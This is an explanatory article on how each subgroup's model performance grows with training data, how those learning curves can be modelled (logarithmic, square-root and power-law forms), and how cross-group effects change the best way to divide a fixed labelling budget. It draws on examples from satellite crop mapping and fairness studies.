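# How Subgroup Performance Grows with Training Data, and When Data from Other Groups Changes the Best Allocation

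## Groups, learning curves and the problem of dividing a data budget

A machine learning model usually does better on the kinds of cases that were common in its training data. Because examples cost money, whoever builds the model has to decide how many to collect from each part of the population it will serve. Suppose a team wants a model that detects deforestation in satellite images of several countries. Forest canopy looks different from one country to the next, so a model that works well in one may work badly in another. People must label the training images by hand, and the budget is fixed, so the team has to choose how many to label in each country. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) uses this case to set out the general problem.

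Togo's Ministry of Agriculture faces a real version of this problem. Its annual survey reaches only 2,000 households, and the ministry wants to use the answers to train a model that maps farming across the whole country from satellite images. The next survey will include a small extra budget for surveying households chosen to improve the model, and households in remote regions cost more to reach. Betti, Sanni and colleagues (2025), who were working on this decision, wrote in *Mapping on a Budget* that no evidence-based guidance existed for designing such a sample. Labelling from the image alone avoids the travel but is still a lot of work. In *A region-wide, multi-year set of crop field boundary labels for Africa*, Estes, Wussah and colleagues (2024) needed more than 42,000 labelling assignments to outline the crop fields in 33,746 images.

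### Terms and notation

A model's training data are the examples used to fit it. The team sets aside other labelled examples as test data and evaluates the model only on those, because a model can score well on its training examples without learning anything that carries over to new ones. Separating the two takes some care with satellite images, since neighbouring tiles look alike. For *Fields of The World*, a collection of farm-field labels from 24 countries, Kerner, Chaudhari and colleagues (2024) grouped adjacent tiles into three-by-three blocks and assigned each whole block to training, validation or testing.

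A group is a predefined part of the population on which the team measures performance separately. Here the groups are countries, which do not overlap and together make up the whole population. The test data must cover every group, however the training data are distributed. *Delineate Anything v2* (2026), a model that outlines farm fields, was trained on 73 million fields spread unevenly over 61 countries but tested on exactly four image patches from each of 100 countries. Each country therefore has the same weight in the test, but four patches are too few to measure performance precisely in any one country.

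| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| K | number of groups |
| n_g | number of training samples from group g |
| n | total number of training samples, n_1 + … + n_K |
| α_g | group g's share of the training data, n_g / n |
| π_g | group g's share of the population |
| c_g | cost of one sample from group g |
| B | total budget |
| R_g | expected error on group g |
| M_g | expected performance on group g |
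| a_g | priority given to performance on group g |

The allocation is the list n_1, …, n_K, or equivalently the total n and the shares α_g. The population share π_g depends on what the team counts as its population. For deforestation, π_g might be group g's share of land area, which Cai and colleagues use, or its share of forest area or of the people who depend on the forest.

To define error, the team first picks a loss, a number for how wrong a prediction is, such as 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The expected error R_g is the average loss on new cases from group g, averaged again over all the training sets the team might have drawn with the same allocation. The second average is needed because two random draws of 200 images from one country produce slightly different models. Performance M_g is defined so that higher is better. The simplest version is accuracy, 1 − R_g, but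 a performance measure can also reflect how much different outcomes matter. For deforestation, Cai and colleagues suggest a score that adds a fixed benefit for every real clearing detected and subtracts a fixed penalty for every false alarm.

A learning curve shows how expected performance or error changes with the training data. Usually its only input is the number of training examples. *Learning Curves for Decision Making in Supervised Machine Learning* (2022), a survey, defines it as a sequence of average performances, one for each training size, and distinguishes it from the "learning curve" that tracks a model during training on one fixed dataset. With K groups, the curve M_g for group g needs K inputs, one for the amount of data from each group, because images from one country may affect performance in another. Most curves flatten as data accumulate, and researchers commonly model them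 with logarithmic, square-root or power-law formulas. But Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, found no universal shape, and their review includes curves on which performance gets worse with more data.

A learning curve also holds everything fixed except the amount of data, including the learning method and the kind of image. These fixed factors can matter more than the allocation. In *Fields of the Planet*, Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) drew the known outlines of farm fields onto grids of different resolution and checked which fields stayed separate. Only 7.5% of fields under half a hectare stayed separate on a grid of 10-metre pixels, against 88.3% at 3 metres. Extra labels on the coarse grid cannot separate the rest, a limit called a floor on the error. When Corley and colleagues switched to 3-metre images but kept the same field outlines and training recipe,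 a combined score for finding fields and drawing their shapes rose from 21.0 to 35.5 out of 100.

The marginal return of a group is the improvement to expect from one more sample from it, or from one more unit of money spent on it. If the team values performance in group k at a_k per unit, then the return on money spent on group g is

(1 / c_g) × Σ_k a_k × (change in M_k from one more sample of group g).

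The sum runs over every group, since a sample from g may help or harm groups other than g.

### The allocation problem and its aims

The team wants to choose n_1, …, n_K so as to

maximise U(M_1, …, M_K) subject to c_1 n_1 + … + c_K n_K ≤ B.

The utility U combines the group performances into one number according to what the team cares about. If every sample costs the same, the budget fixes n and the team chooses only the shares α_g. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021) study this case in *Representation Matters*. If costs differ, n also depends on the shares, because n = B / Σ_g α_g c_g, so moving money towards an expensive country shrinks the whole dataset. Cai and colleagues point out that standard optimisation methods solve the problem efficiently when U is a weighted sum and the curves are known and concave (each further sample adds no more than the one before). But the team seldom knows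 the curves before it buys the data.

Three choices of U are common. One aims for the lowest average error over the whole population. Rolf and colleagues start from the fact that this error equals Σ_g π_g R_g, so each group counts in proportion to its size.

The second is the best priority-weighted sum, Σ_g a_g M_g, in which the team sets the weights. Setting a_g = π_g recovers the population average, but the team can have reasons to choose other weights. Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney (2025), in *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, consider a population in which 90% belong to one group. They write that weights of 0.9 and 0.1 would be natural, but that a hospital or an employer might choose 0.5 and 0.5 so that the larger group does not overshadow the smaller. In the deforestation case, the team might raise a_g for a country whose regulators can act on the model's results, or for one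 that earlier research neglected.

The third aim is the best result for the worst-off group, which means maximising the smallest M_g. Kerner and colleagues suggest that users of their data report results for each country, the mean across countries, or the minimum, which corresponds to this third aim. The mean across countries is a priority-weighted sum with equal priorities, and can differ a good deal from the population average when some countries are much larger than others.

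Equal performance for all groups is a different goal from any of these, and pursuing it can lead a team to choose an allocation that is worse for every group. Cai and colleagues compare an allocation that gives three groups performances of 1, 1 and 1 with one that gives them 2, 3 and 4. If U is the sum of the performances minus b times the sum of the groups' distances from the mean, the first scores 3 and the second 9 − 2b, so the team prefers the first whenever b is above 3. Maximising the lowest group's performance would never lead to that choice.

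The priorities a_g, which weight each group's results, are easy to confuse with the shares α_g, which divide data purchases among the groups. Suppose one country holds 80% of the population and another holds 20%. Buying 100 more images from the large country would raise accuracy there by 0.1 points, while buying them from the small country would raise accuracy there by 1 point, and neither purchase would affect accuracy in the other country. The population average would rise by 0.08 points with the first purchase and 0.2 points with the second, so a team that cares only about that average should buy from the small country.

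### Equal and proportional sampling

Equal sampling takes the same number from every group, n_g = n / K. Proportional sampling, which Cai and colleagues call representative sampling, matches the training data to the population, α_g = π_g. Both are common defaults. Kerner and colleagues moved towards equal sampling when they cut down the large European datasets in their collection, taking two to four areas from each of those countries, because full coverage would have skewed the collection towards them. Estes and colleagues came closer to proportional sampling, drawing sites at random from likely cropland south of the Sahara so that the sample would represent the region's croplands.

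Equal sampling needs only the number of groups, and proportional sampling needs only their population shares, so a team can apply either rule on the first day. But neither rule uses a learning curve to estimate how the next sample would affect the model, or accounts for what that sample costs. Cai and colleagues grant that such simple rules are useful when a dataset will serve many purposes or its purpose is poorly specified, but the rules can waste money when the task and budget are definite.

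Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, describe a planner with $1,000 to estimate the average body mass index of a state's adults, of whom 25% are physically active and 75% inactive. A rural clinic charges $2 per measurement, and its patients have the same mix of active and inactive adults as the state. An urban clinic charges $1, but 80% of its patients are active. To match the population, the planner would spend everything at the rural clinic and get 500 measurements. The best plan takes 424 measurements there and 152 at the urban clinic, which yields about 228 active and 348 inactive people. The planner then averages each group separately and weights the averages by 25% and 75%. By the paper's formula, the resulting estimate is as precise as one from about 529 measurements that match the population, a gain of 6% over proportional sampling.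 Spending the whole budget at the cheaper urban clinic buys 1,000 measurements, but the estimate is only as precise as one from about 346 matched measurements.

A third habit, buying whatever data is cheapest, can also produce a worse model. Betti and colleagues tested it in simulations on soil data from Togo, where areas outside the original survey regions cost more. At the largest budget, buying as many clusters of sites as possible produced a model that explained 13% of the variation in the soil measurements, compared with 23% for a plan that assumed a learning curve for each region. Picking clusters at random, regardless of cost, explained 20%, so much of the benefit came from spreading the sample out. In their other tasks, the differences between methods were often within one standard deviation.

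### Cross-group effects

The team usually trains a single model on images from all the countries, so labels from one country can change performance in another, for instance because the two have similar vegetation. Such a change is a cross-group effect. Without cross-group effects, the team could study each country separately. These effects can take two forms, which have different consequences for the budget.

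A level effect shifts a group's performance by a fixed amount, regardless of how much of its own data the group has. A slope effect changes how much the group gains from more of its own data. The invented figures below show accuracy in country A, in percent, with and without 500 training images from country B.

| Images from country B | Accuracy with 100 images from A | Accuracy with 200 images from A | Gain from the extra 100 |
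|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 500, level effect only | 65 | 75 | 10 |
| 500, slope effect as well | 68 | 71 | 3 |

If B's images have only a level effect, the team should count the 5 points they add in A, but buying more images from A improves performance by as much as before. With the slope effect, B's images already provide much of the improvement that A's would have provided, so another 100 images from A add 3 points instead of 10. The value of buying images from A then depends on what the team has bought from B. (A slope effect can also run the other way, when B's images make A's more useful.) In symbols, under a pure level effect M_A is the sum of a function of n_A and a function of n_B, while under a slope effect the derivative of M_A with respect to n_A changes with n_B. Cai and colleagues prove that a simple step-by-step buying rule is optimal under a condition that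 allows level effects but excludes slope effects.

Kerner and colleagues measured roughly what the invented table describes. They trained models on farm fields in other countries, tested them on fields in Cambodia and Vietnam, then trained them further on local labels and tested them again. The score is intersection over union, which is the area shared by the predicted and true fields divided by the total area they cover.

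| First trained on | Before local labels | After local labels | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 0.04 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Seven European countries | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| All other countries in the collection | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.12 |

Adding the same local labels improved performance by 0.44 when the model had first been trained on Dutch data alone, and by 0.12 when it had first been trained on the whole collection. The choice of first training set had a large effect on the gain from local labels (the slope), as well as on performance before they were added (the level). Part of the difference in gain may arise because error in 10-metre images cannot fall below some minimum. The first training sets also differed in both size and variety, and each result comes from a single random seed.

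Adding training data from another source can also worsen expected performance on a group, which is called a negative data externality. In the same experiments, before training on any Indian labels, a model trained on France scored 0.51 in India, while a model trained on seven European countries, including France, scored 0.16. These scores are less reliable because the Indian labels mark only some of the fields, but the seven-country model also found a much smaller share of the labelled field area, 0.16 compared with 0.60 for the France model. After training on Indian labels, the France model scored 0.50 and the seven-country model 0.54, so the local data did not improve the first model but raised the second model's score by 0.38.

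## Logarithmic, square-root and power-law curves

If the data from other groups stay fixed, a group's expected performance depends only on n, the number of samples the team has from that group. The three common forms of this curve have the following formulas and marginal returns.

| Form | Formula | Return from one more sample | Fall in the return when n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square-root utility | a + b√n | b / (2√n) | 29% |
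| Logarithmic utility | a + b ln n | b / n | 50% |
| Power-law error | δ + b n^(−p) | p b n^(−(1+p)) | 53% if p = 0.1, 65% if p = 0.5 |

The first two formulas give utility, meaning the value of the group's performance on whatever scale the team uses. The third gives error, so its return is the reduction in error. The error falls toward a floor of δ, at a rate set by the exponent p. Each return is a derivative, which is a good approximation unless n is very small.

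All three curves belong to the same family,

u(n) = (n^k − 1) / k,

and differ only in k, apart from a shift and a positive scale factor. The derivative of u is n^(k−1), so k alone determines how quickly returns diminish. Setting k = 1/2 gives 2√n − 2, the square-root form. Setting k = −p gives (1 − n^(−p)) / p, which rises exactly as a power-law error falls. At k = 0 the formula reads 0/0, but it has a limit. For small k, n^k = e^(k ln n) is close to 1 + k ln n, and subtracting 1 and dividing by k leaves ln n. The logarithm therefore sits between the square root and the power laws, and a power law with a small exponent is hard to tell from a logarithm over a limited range.

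"Utility grows as the square root of n" is easily confused with "error falls as one over the square root of n". The first has k = 1/2 and the second has k = −1/2. Going from 100 to 10,000 samples divides the marginal return by 10 in the first case and by 1,000 in the second. Both curves can describe the same data. The average of n measurements has a standard error proportional to 1/√n, so a team that judges the average by its standard error gets the second curve. A team that uses a signal-to-noise ratio, which has the standard error in the denominator, gets the first.

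### Bounded scores

Accuracy cannot exceed 100%, but the square-root and logarithmic forms grow without limit. Only family members with negative k level off, at 1/p when k = −p. Viering and Loog call the logarithm suspect because a form that grows forever must eventually fit a bounded score arbitrarily badly. *Seer* (2026), a work on fitting learning curves, gives the example of a formula that predicts 101% accuracy.

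The problem can appear well before a dataset becomes very large. Suppose a model has an accuracy of 60% with 1,000 samples and 65% with 2,000. Logarithmic, square-root and power-law curves can all pass through both points. The power law that does so, assuming no floor on the error, has an exponent of about 0.19.

| Samples | Square root | Logarithm | Power law, no floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
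| 2,000 | 65% | 65% | 65% |
| 4,000 | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| 16,000 | 96% | 80% | 77% |
| 256,000 | 241% | 100% | 86% |

Under the logarithmic form, each doubling of the data adds the same 5 points, so predicted accuracy reaches 100% after eight doublings from 1,000 samples and exceeds it after a ninth. The three forms also give different estimates for amounts of data a team might realistically buy. To reach 80% accuracy, the team would need about 7,100 samples under the square-root form, 16,000 under the logarithmic form and 36,500 under the power law.

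Mahmood, Lucas and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Data Collection for Machine Learning*, warn that even small errors in an estimated curve can lead a team to buy far too much or too little data. They list the power law, the logarithm, and two formulas that level off, one based on the arctangent and the other on an algebraic root.

A logarithmic curve can still be a reasonable summary over the range a team has measured. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026), which studies models that classify motion-sensor readings, fits accuracy with a log(n) + b. The researchers trained models on several random subsets at each of ten training sizes, then fitted the curve to the average accuracy at each size.

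### The cost of a small exponent

Under a power law, the part of the error above the floor is b n^(−p). Halving it takes 2^(1/p) times as much data, whatever the starting point. That is 4 times as much at p = 0.5 and 1,024 times as much at p = 0.1.

Fitting a power law requires subtracting the floor first. Suppose the error is 30%, the floor is 10% and p = 0.5. Quadrupling the data halves the 20 points above the floor and brings the error to 20%, and quadrupling it again brings the error to 15%. Fitting a plain power law to each step without subtracting the floor would give exponents of about 0.29 and 0.21 instead of 0.5. *Scaling Laws For Deep Learning Based Image Reconstruction* (2022) shows, in a simplified problem where the best possible error is known, that leaving the floor in makes the exponent look smaller.

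### Where exponents come from

Estimating a fixed number of parameters often gives p = 1. The simplest case has one parameter, the mean of a quantity with variance σ². If the team predicts every new case with the average of n samples, the expected squared error is σ² + σ²/n, so the error above the floor of σ² falls as 1/n. The exponent depends on the loss, because the unsquared distance between the average and the true mean falls as 1/√n. Viering and Loog describe a more general result by Amari and Murata for models that predict probabilities. If the model has d parameters and the team picks the values that make the training data most probable, the expected loss is approximately H₀ + d/(2n), where H₀ is the lowest loss possible.

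A second source of exponents is learning theory's worst-case bounds, which limit the error for every possible distribution of data. The standard bounds fall as 1/n if the model class contains a perfect rule and as 1/√n if it does not. But the worst distribution can change with n, while a team collects data from one fixed distribution. Viering and Loog point out that the team's actual curve only has to stay below the bound and can fall much faster, even exponentially.

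Measured exponents for neural networks are often much smaller than either theory suggests. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on random subsets of large datasets and looked for the best model size at each amount of data. The last column below is calculated from their exponents, assuming the trend continues and there is no floor.

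| Task and measure | Exponent p | Data needed to halve the measure |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, error of the top guess | 0.309 | 9 times |
| Speech recognition, character error rate | 0.299 | 10 times |
| Translation, error per token (word or word piece) | 0.128 | 225 times |
| Predicting the next character, log loss | 0.094 | 1,600 times |
| Predicting the next word, log loss | 0.066 | 39,000 times |

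The two language-modelling figures are unrealistic as forecasts because nobody can predict text perfectly, so the loss must have a floor. Leaving out the floor may also have made the translation exponent too small. When Hestness and colleagues kept the size of the translation model fixed and included a floor in the formula, they got exponents of 0.30 and 0.36. According to Viering and Loog, Hoiem and colleagues also allowed for a floor and found exponents of 0.3 to 0.7.

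The exponent also depends on the error measure. For the same image classifiers, Hestness and colleagues found an exponent of 0.488 when they counted an answer as correct if the right class was among the model's top five guesses. Halving that error would take about 4 times the data instead of 9. Changing the network had less effect on the exponent. Two quite different designs for predicting words had almost the same exponent, and a better design lowered the whole curve without making it steeper.

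One explanation for small exponents is that flexible models have to learn a pattern piece by piece, from examples near each new case. Spread n examples through a space with D dimensions, and the typical gap between neighbours shrinks as n^(−1/D). If the right answer changes no faster than in proportion to distance, then copying the answer of the nearest example gives an error that shrinks at the same rate, so p = 1/D. In ten dimensions, halving the gap takes 2^10 = 1,024 times as many examples. (The relevant D is the number of ways in which the cases really vary, which is usually far below the number of pixels in an image.)

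Smoother patterns are easier to learn because a model can infer more about the space between examples. For Gaussian processes (a flexible statistical method) with a single input, Viering and Loog give an exponent of 1/2 for very rough patterns and close to 1 for very smooth ones. *Scaling Laws for Deep Learning* (2021) says that theories based on this kind of approximation explain why error falls as a power of the data, but do not explain the floor.

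Another explanation is that some situations are much rarer than others. Novikov (2026), in *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems*, analyses a learner that masters a situation the first time it comes up and never forgets it. If situation i has probability q_i, the chance that the next case is still unfamiliar after n samples is

Σ_i q_i (1 − q_i)^n.

With K equally common situations, this is roughly e^(−n/K), an exponential curve. For K = 1,000, every 693 further samples halve the error, however many the learner already has. But if the i-th most common situation has probability proportional to i^(−(1+s)), after n samples the learner has seen most of the situations with probability above 1/n. The less common situations have a combined probability proportional to n^(−s/(1+s)), so the curve is a power law with p = s/(1+s). For s = 1 the exponent is 0.5, and for s = 0.1, where rare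 situations make up much more of the total probability, it is about 0.09.

Novikov's model omits generalisation, a serious gap in a theory of machine learning, so mastering one situation never helps with a similar one. It does show that the shape of a curve can depend on the variety in the data as much as on the learner. Novikov also concludes that several mechanisms produce curves of the same shape. A team that sees a power law therefore cannot tell which mechanism produced it and has to measure the exponent for its own task.

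### Near-guessing, power law and floor

The formulas describe only part of a typical curve, which Hestness and colleagues divide into three regions. In the first, the model has too few examples to do better than guessing. When they trained classifiers on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the error stayed near the 99.9% expected from random guesses with fewer than about 25 images per class.

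In this region, the first samples barely improve performance and later ones improve it more. None of the three formulas can reproduce this, because in each the first sample gives the largest gain. A team that fits a curve to a very small sample may therefore conclude that a group does not benefit from data when it does not have enough yet. How long the region lasts depends on the task. *Slice Tuner* (Tae and Whang, 2021), which presents a system for deciding how much data to buy for each group, reports that in its authors' experience tens of examples were enough to leave the region.

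In the second region, error falls as a power of n. If the floor is small compared with the error, the curve is a straight line with slope −p on log-log axes. In the third region, the error approaches its floor, which comes partly from outcomes that the inputs do not determine and partly from wrong labels.

The model's size can also impose a floor. In the speech experiments of Hestness and colleagues, a network with 1.7 million parameters stopped improving at around 170 hours of audio, and one with 6 million at around 860 hours. A team that sees a group's curve flatten should therefore try a larger model before deciding that more data from that group is useless. Hestness and colleagues did not reach the final floor on any of their real tasks, and confirmed its existence only on toy problems.

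Progress can also slow because new data repeat the old. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Language Models*, analysed more than 400 models and found that performance improved more slowly than the usual scaling laws predict when the training data were highly redundant. In the satellite example, 1,000 more tiles from a district the team has already covered may improve performance less than a curve fitted to varied tiles predicts.

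### How well the forms fit real curves

Hestness and colleagues found power laws in all four fields they tested: translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition. Their training subsets spanned two to three orders of magnitude in size. But Viering and Loog object that Hestness and colleagues did not compare the power law with other formulas or analyse how well it fitted. The pattern also depended on retuning the model for each amount of data, so a team that keeps its settings fixed may see a less regular curve.

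Studies that compared formulas disagree about which fits best. Viering and Loog report that a power law with a floor often does well, including in a study of machine translation with 30 settings. However, Brumen and colleagues trained decision trees on 121 datasets and found a formula that fitted well for only 86 of the curves. An exponential with a floor fitted best for 64 of these, and a power law with a floor for 13. In Singh's study of four datasets, the logarithm fitted best, but Singh did not test a power law with a floor.

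Averaging may partly explain the disagreement. Viering and Loog mention a long debate in psychology over whether individual people learn exponentially while the average of their curves looks like a power law. Similarly, each rare situation in Novikov's sum contributes an exponential, and these exponentials can add up to a power law.

Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025) examined whether real learning curves fall steadily at all. For *LCDB 1.1*, a database of learning curves, they trained a range of standard methods on 72 carefully chosen classification datasets. They trained each method 25 times at every sample size, with sizes close enough together to catch short-lived changes. They call a curve non-monotone if error is significantly higher at some size than at a smaller one, and non-convex if the curve rises significantly above a straight line between two of its points, which means that returns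 increased somewhere instead of diminishing.

Of the curves for data in its original units, 11.1% were non-monotone, 10.3% were non-convex, and 14.3% were one or both. The test could produce up to 5% false alarms in the worst case, so the true share may be lower, but chance alone does not explain the result. The test also probably missed some violations, because its corrections for multiple comparisons are strict. An earlier version of the database, with a quarter as many sample sizes, gave only 8.1%.

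The violations were concentrated in a few methods:

| Method | Curves that were non-monotone or non-convex |
|---|---|
| Decision tree | 1.5% |
| Random forest | 3.0% |
| Logistic regression | 5.3% |
| Small neural network (multilayer perceptron) | 27.9% |
| Linear discriminant analysis | 37.7% |
| Support vector machine with a sigmoid kernel | 58.1% |

Some of these failures are temporary. Linear discriminant analysis, which separates classes with a straight boundary, tends to get worse as the number of samples nears the number of input features, then recovers. Yan and colleagues call this peaking and found it in 4.4% of curves. In another 7.1%, the error at the largest size they tested was still significantly above an earlier low, a pattern called dipping. Viering and Loog say dipping happens when the model class does not contain the right answer and the method minimises something other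 than the error the team cares about, so more data brings the method closer to the wrong solution.

Rescaling the inputs to a common range helped some methods and largely fixed the neural network's curves. But the more effective of the two scalings tested reduced the overall share of badly behaved curves only from 14.3% to 11.2%. Non-monotone curves were also harder to fit. When Yan and colleagues fitted a four-parameter power law, the typical squared error was more than ten times larger on these curves than on monotone ones.

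Yan and colleagues used mostly classical methods, with default settings, on tabular data, so the 14.3% is a poor guide to a large, well-tuned image model. But it gives a team using classical methods good reason to check the curve before relying on diminishing returns, which the standard methods for optimising a data budget assume.

### Log-linear gains and concept frequency

Recent evidence for logarithmic improvement comes largely from models trained on web data, in which some concepts are far more common than others. *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues, 2024) examined 34 models trained on five collections of captioned images: ten versions of CLIP, which matches images with text, and 24 image generators. For each of 4,029 concepts from standard tests, the researchers counted the training examples in which the concept appeared in both the image and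 the caption. They then compared these counts with the models' performance on each concept, without further training for the test.

Performance rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of the number of training examples. A concept with ten times as many examples as another scored higher by a roughly constant amount, whether the two were rare or common. One possible explanation was that common concepts had more training images that closely resembled the test images. But the trend remained when Udandarao and colleagues removed the 50 million most similar examples from a collection of 200 million and trained models on the rest. They also found it in a model trained entirely on synthetic images and captions.

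*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up on retrieving images from captions and captions from images, found an approximately linear trend that flattened for the best models as their success rate neared 100%. The trend also held for combinations of objects that never occurred together in training, so the researchers could predict performance on them from how common each object was separately. But these separate counts may not be enough, because *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that CLIP's accuracy also correlates strongly with how often two concepts appear together, relative to chance.

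Language models show a similar pattern for facts. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and scored the answers from 0 to 1 for being real and relevant. They could not see the training data, so they used the number of published works on a topic, S, as a stand-in for how often the topic appeared in it. For 16 models of known size, the scores followed a sigmoid curve in the logarithms of S and model size, which together explained 60% of the variation.

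Near the middle of the S-shape, the fitted curve is close to a logarithm. It rises by about 0.115 for each tenfold increase in S at a score of 0.5, but by only about 0.04 at a score of 0.9. Near the top, the remaining error is approximately proportional to S^(−0.2), which is a power law. The same curve can therefore look logarithmic when measured near its middle and like a power law when measured near its top. Smith and colleagues chose the S-shape partly because it keeps scores between 0 and 1, and they say their data are consistent with it but do not rule out other shapes.

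A small exponent could also explain why so many trends look logarithmic. After a tenfold increase in data, a power law with p = 0.07 and no floor leaves 85% of the error, while a logarithmic curve with the same starting error and slope leaves 84%. Few experiments are precise enough to detect that difference. After a thousandfold increase, the figures are 62% and 52%, so the choice of curve matters a good deal for a long extrapolation.

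All of these studies compare different concepts or topics within the same trained model. Rare concepts may also be harder. For example, a particular airliner variant is both less common in photographs than a dog and more difficult to recognise. The slope across concepts may therefore differ from the gain from adding examples of one concept. To measure that gain for a group, researchers have to change the amount of data from that group and retrain the model.

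## Learning curves fitted to separate groups

Two groups with equal amounts of training data can gain different amounts from the next sample. For example, the error might be 5 + 200/√n percent in country A and 15 + 100/√n percent in country B, where n is the number of images from that country and images from elsewhere have no effect.

| Images from each country | Error in A | Error in B |
|---|---|---|
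| 25 | 45% | 35% |
| 100 | 25% | 25% |
| 400 | 15% | 20% |
| 10,000 | 7% | 16% |

With 100 images each, the two countries have the same error, but one more image lowers it by about 0.1 points in A and 0.05 points in B. When both have the same number of images, A has the higher error below 100 images, and B does above 100.

### Why groups of equal size differ

One cause is label noise. If annotators mislabel 10% of the plots in B at random, including those in the test set, even a perfect model's predictions will differ from about 10% of the test labels. Noise also slows learning. If the team predicts with a simple average, doubling the variance of the data doubles both the floor and the part of the error that falls with more samples.

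Another cause is variety within the group. A country with several types of forest needs more images to cover them all. In Novikov's model of equally common situations, a group with twice as many situations needs about twice as much data to reach the same error.

The inputs may also be less informative for one group. Most fields under half a hectare blur into their neighbours in 10-metre images, so the error floor is higher for a country of smallholdings than for a country of large farms.

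Consistent labelling mistakes are harder to notice than random ones. If annotators in one country always mark thinned forest as intact, the model learns to do the same, and its answers match the test labels, which contain the same mistake. Rolf and colleagues warn that an allocation chosen to maximise accuracy on such labels would not serve the group.

### Bias, variance and noise

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (Chen, Johansson and Sontag, 2018) splits each group's error into three parts, each with a different remedy. If a model is trained many times on different random samples of the same size, the main prediction for a new case is the average of the trained models' answers, or the majority vote if the answers are yes or no. The best prediction is the one with the lowest expected loss given the inputs.

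| Part of the error | Meaning | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Loss that remains even with the best prediction | Measure more variables |
| Bias | Loss of the main prediction relative to the best one | Change the model |
| Variance | Average loss of the individual models' predictions relative to the main one | Collect more samples |

A group's error is the sum of its noise, bias and variance, so the gap in error between two groups is the sum of their gaps in each. For yes-or-no answers, variance counts negatively wherever the majority vote differs from the best prediction, because models that differ from the majority there match the best prediction. If the noise differs between groups, a model can equalise their errors only with more information or by predicting worse than it could for at least one group.

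Chen and colleagues assume that each group's error follows a power law with its own exponent and floor. The part that falls with more data is mainly variance, while the floor combines noise with any bias that remains. A fitted curve can therefore show how much error comes from a shortage of data, but it cannot separate noise from bias. Trying a second model helps because noise is the same for every model, so any difference between the two models' errors that remains after accounting for variance is a difference in bias.

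In one test, a random forest (a set of decision trees that vote) predicted from US census data whether people earned over $50,000 a year. It missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people cut this gap by 40%, and the fitted curves put the gap at about 4 points with unlimited data. The model also wrongly predicted a high income for 11.1% of lower-earning men and 3.3% of lower-earning women, a gap of about 8 points, and the fitted curves put this gap at 8 points even with unlimited data.

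Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men. In all other jobs the figures were much closer, at 54.3% and 46.1%. Chen and colleagues suggest that the census variables explain managers' salaries better for men than for women, and that finer job categories might reduce the gap.

The researchers found a clearer reason to add variables to a model that used clinical notes to predict which intensive-care patients would die in hospital. Its error rates for cancer patients ranged from 12% to 30% across five ethnic groups. The researchers estimated that more notes would not improve predictions for these patients, and recommended adding laboratory results and more detailed medical histories instead.

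For book reviews, Chen and colleagues' results instead suggested that more data could close the gap. A model that predicted star ratings from the text had a mean squared error of 0.358 on reviews of books by women, which made up 18% of the total, and 0.224 on reviews of books by men, but the fitted floors were almost equal, at 0.0013 and 0.0011. In a second experiment, which supported this conclusion, they kept the number of reviews of men's books at 1,939 and added reviews of women's books until the numbers were equal. The error for women's books fell well below the error for men's. The fitted floors are hard to believe, however, because they imply that the text of a review determines its rating almost exactly. Chen and colleagues also use simulated data with known noise to show that it is difficult to find a floor by extending a curve.

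The census and hospital experiments enlarged the whole training set, so every group's data grew together. The curves therefore cannot show whether a group improved because of its own added samples or those of other groups. Both probably mattered, since in preliminary tests a single model trained on all the data had lower errors for both groups than separate models trained on each.

### A curve with own and pooled data

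Rolf and colleagues separate the two influences by adding a term for the total amount of data:

R_g ≈ σ_g² n_g^(−p) + τ_g² n^(−q) + δ_g.

The first term falls as the team collects more data from group g. The second, pooled term falls with every sample from any group. The constants σ_g² and τ_g² set the sizes of these two terms, and δ_g is the floor. The formula applies only once group g has some minimum number of samples.

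If the team trains a separate model for each group, other groups' data cannot matter, so τ_g = 0. If groups are irrelevant to prediction and the model correctly ignores them, then σ_g = 0 and a sample is equally useful whichever group it comes from. Groups would be irrelevant if, for example, deforestation looked the same in every country.

The third case lies in between. A linear model predicts an outcome from d features that work the same way in groups A and B, but outcomes in one group are higher by a fixed amount. Each group therefore needs its own intercept, the constant in the equation. If random variation in the outcomes has variance v and the team fits the model by least squares, the expected squared error on group A is approximately

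v + v/n_A + v d/(n − d − 1).

The first part is the random variation itself, which sets the lowest possible error. The second comes from estimating A's intercept. If the team already knew the effects of the features, it would subtract them from the outcomes in A's n_A samples and average the remainders to estimate the intercept. That average has variance v/n_A, which samples from B cannot reduce. The third part comes from estimating the effects of the d features, and samples from both groups contribute equally to those estimates.

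The full derivation by Rolf and colleagues assumes normally distributed features with a mean of zero. It includes an extra term of at most v d/(n_A (n − d − 2)), because errors in the estimated effects add error to the intercept. When n is much larger than d, this term is small and the result matches their general formula with p = q = 1, σ_g² = v, τ_g² = v d and δ_g = v.

For example, with v = 1, 20 features, and 50 samples from A and 950 from B, another 50 samples from A lower the error on A by about 0.011, while another 50 from B lower it by about 0.001. B's data helps estimate everything the groups share, but half of the error on A that more data could remove comes from estimating A's intercept.

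Rolf and colleagues saw something similar in real data. When they gave models each person's group membership, the models often did worse on a group with very few training samples. The researchers think the models had too little data to learn the parts specific to that group.

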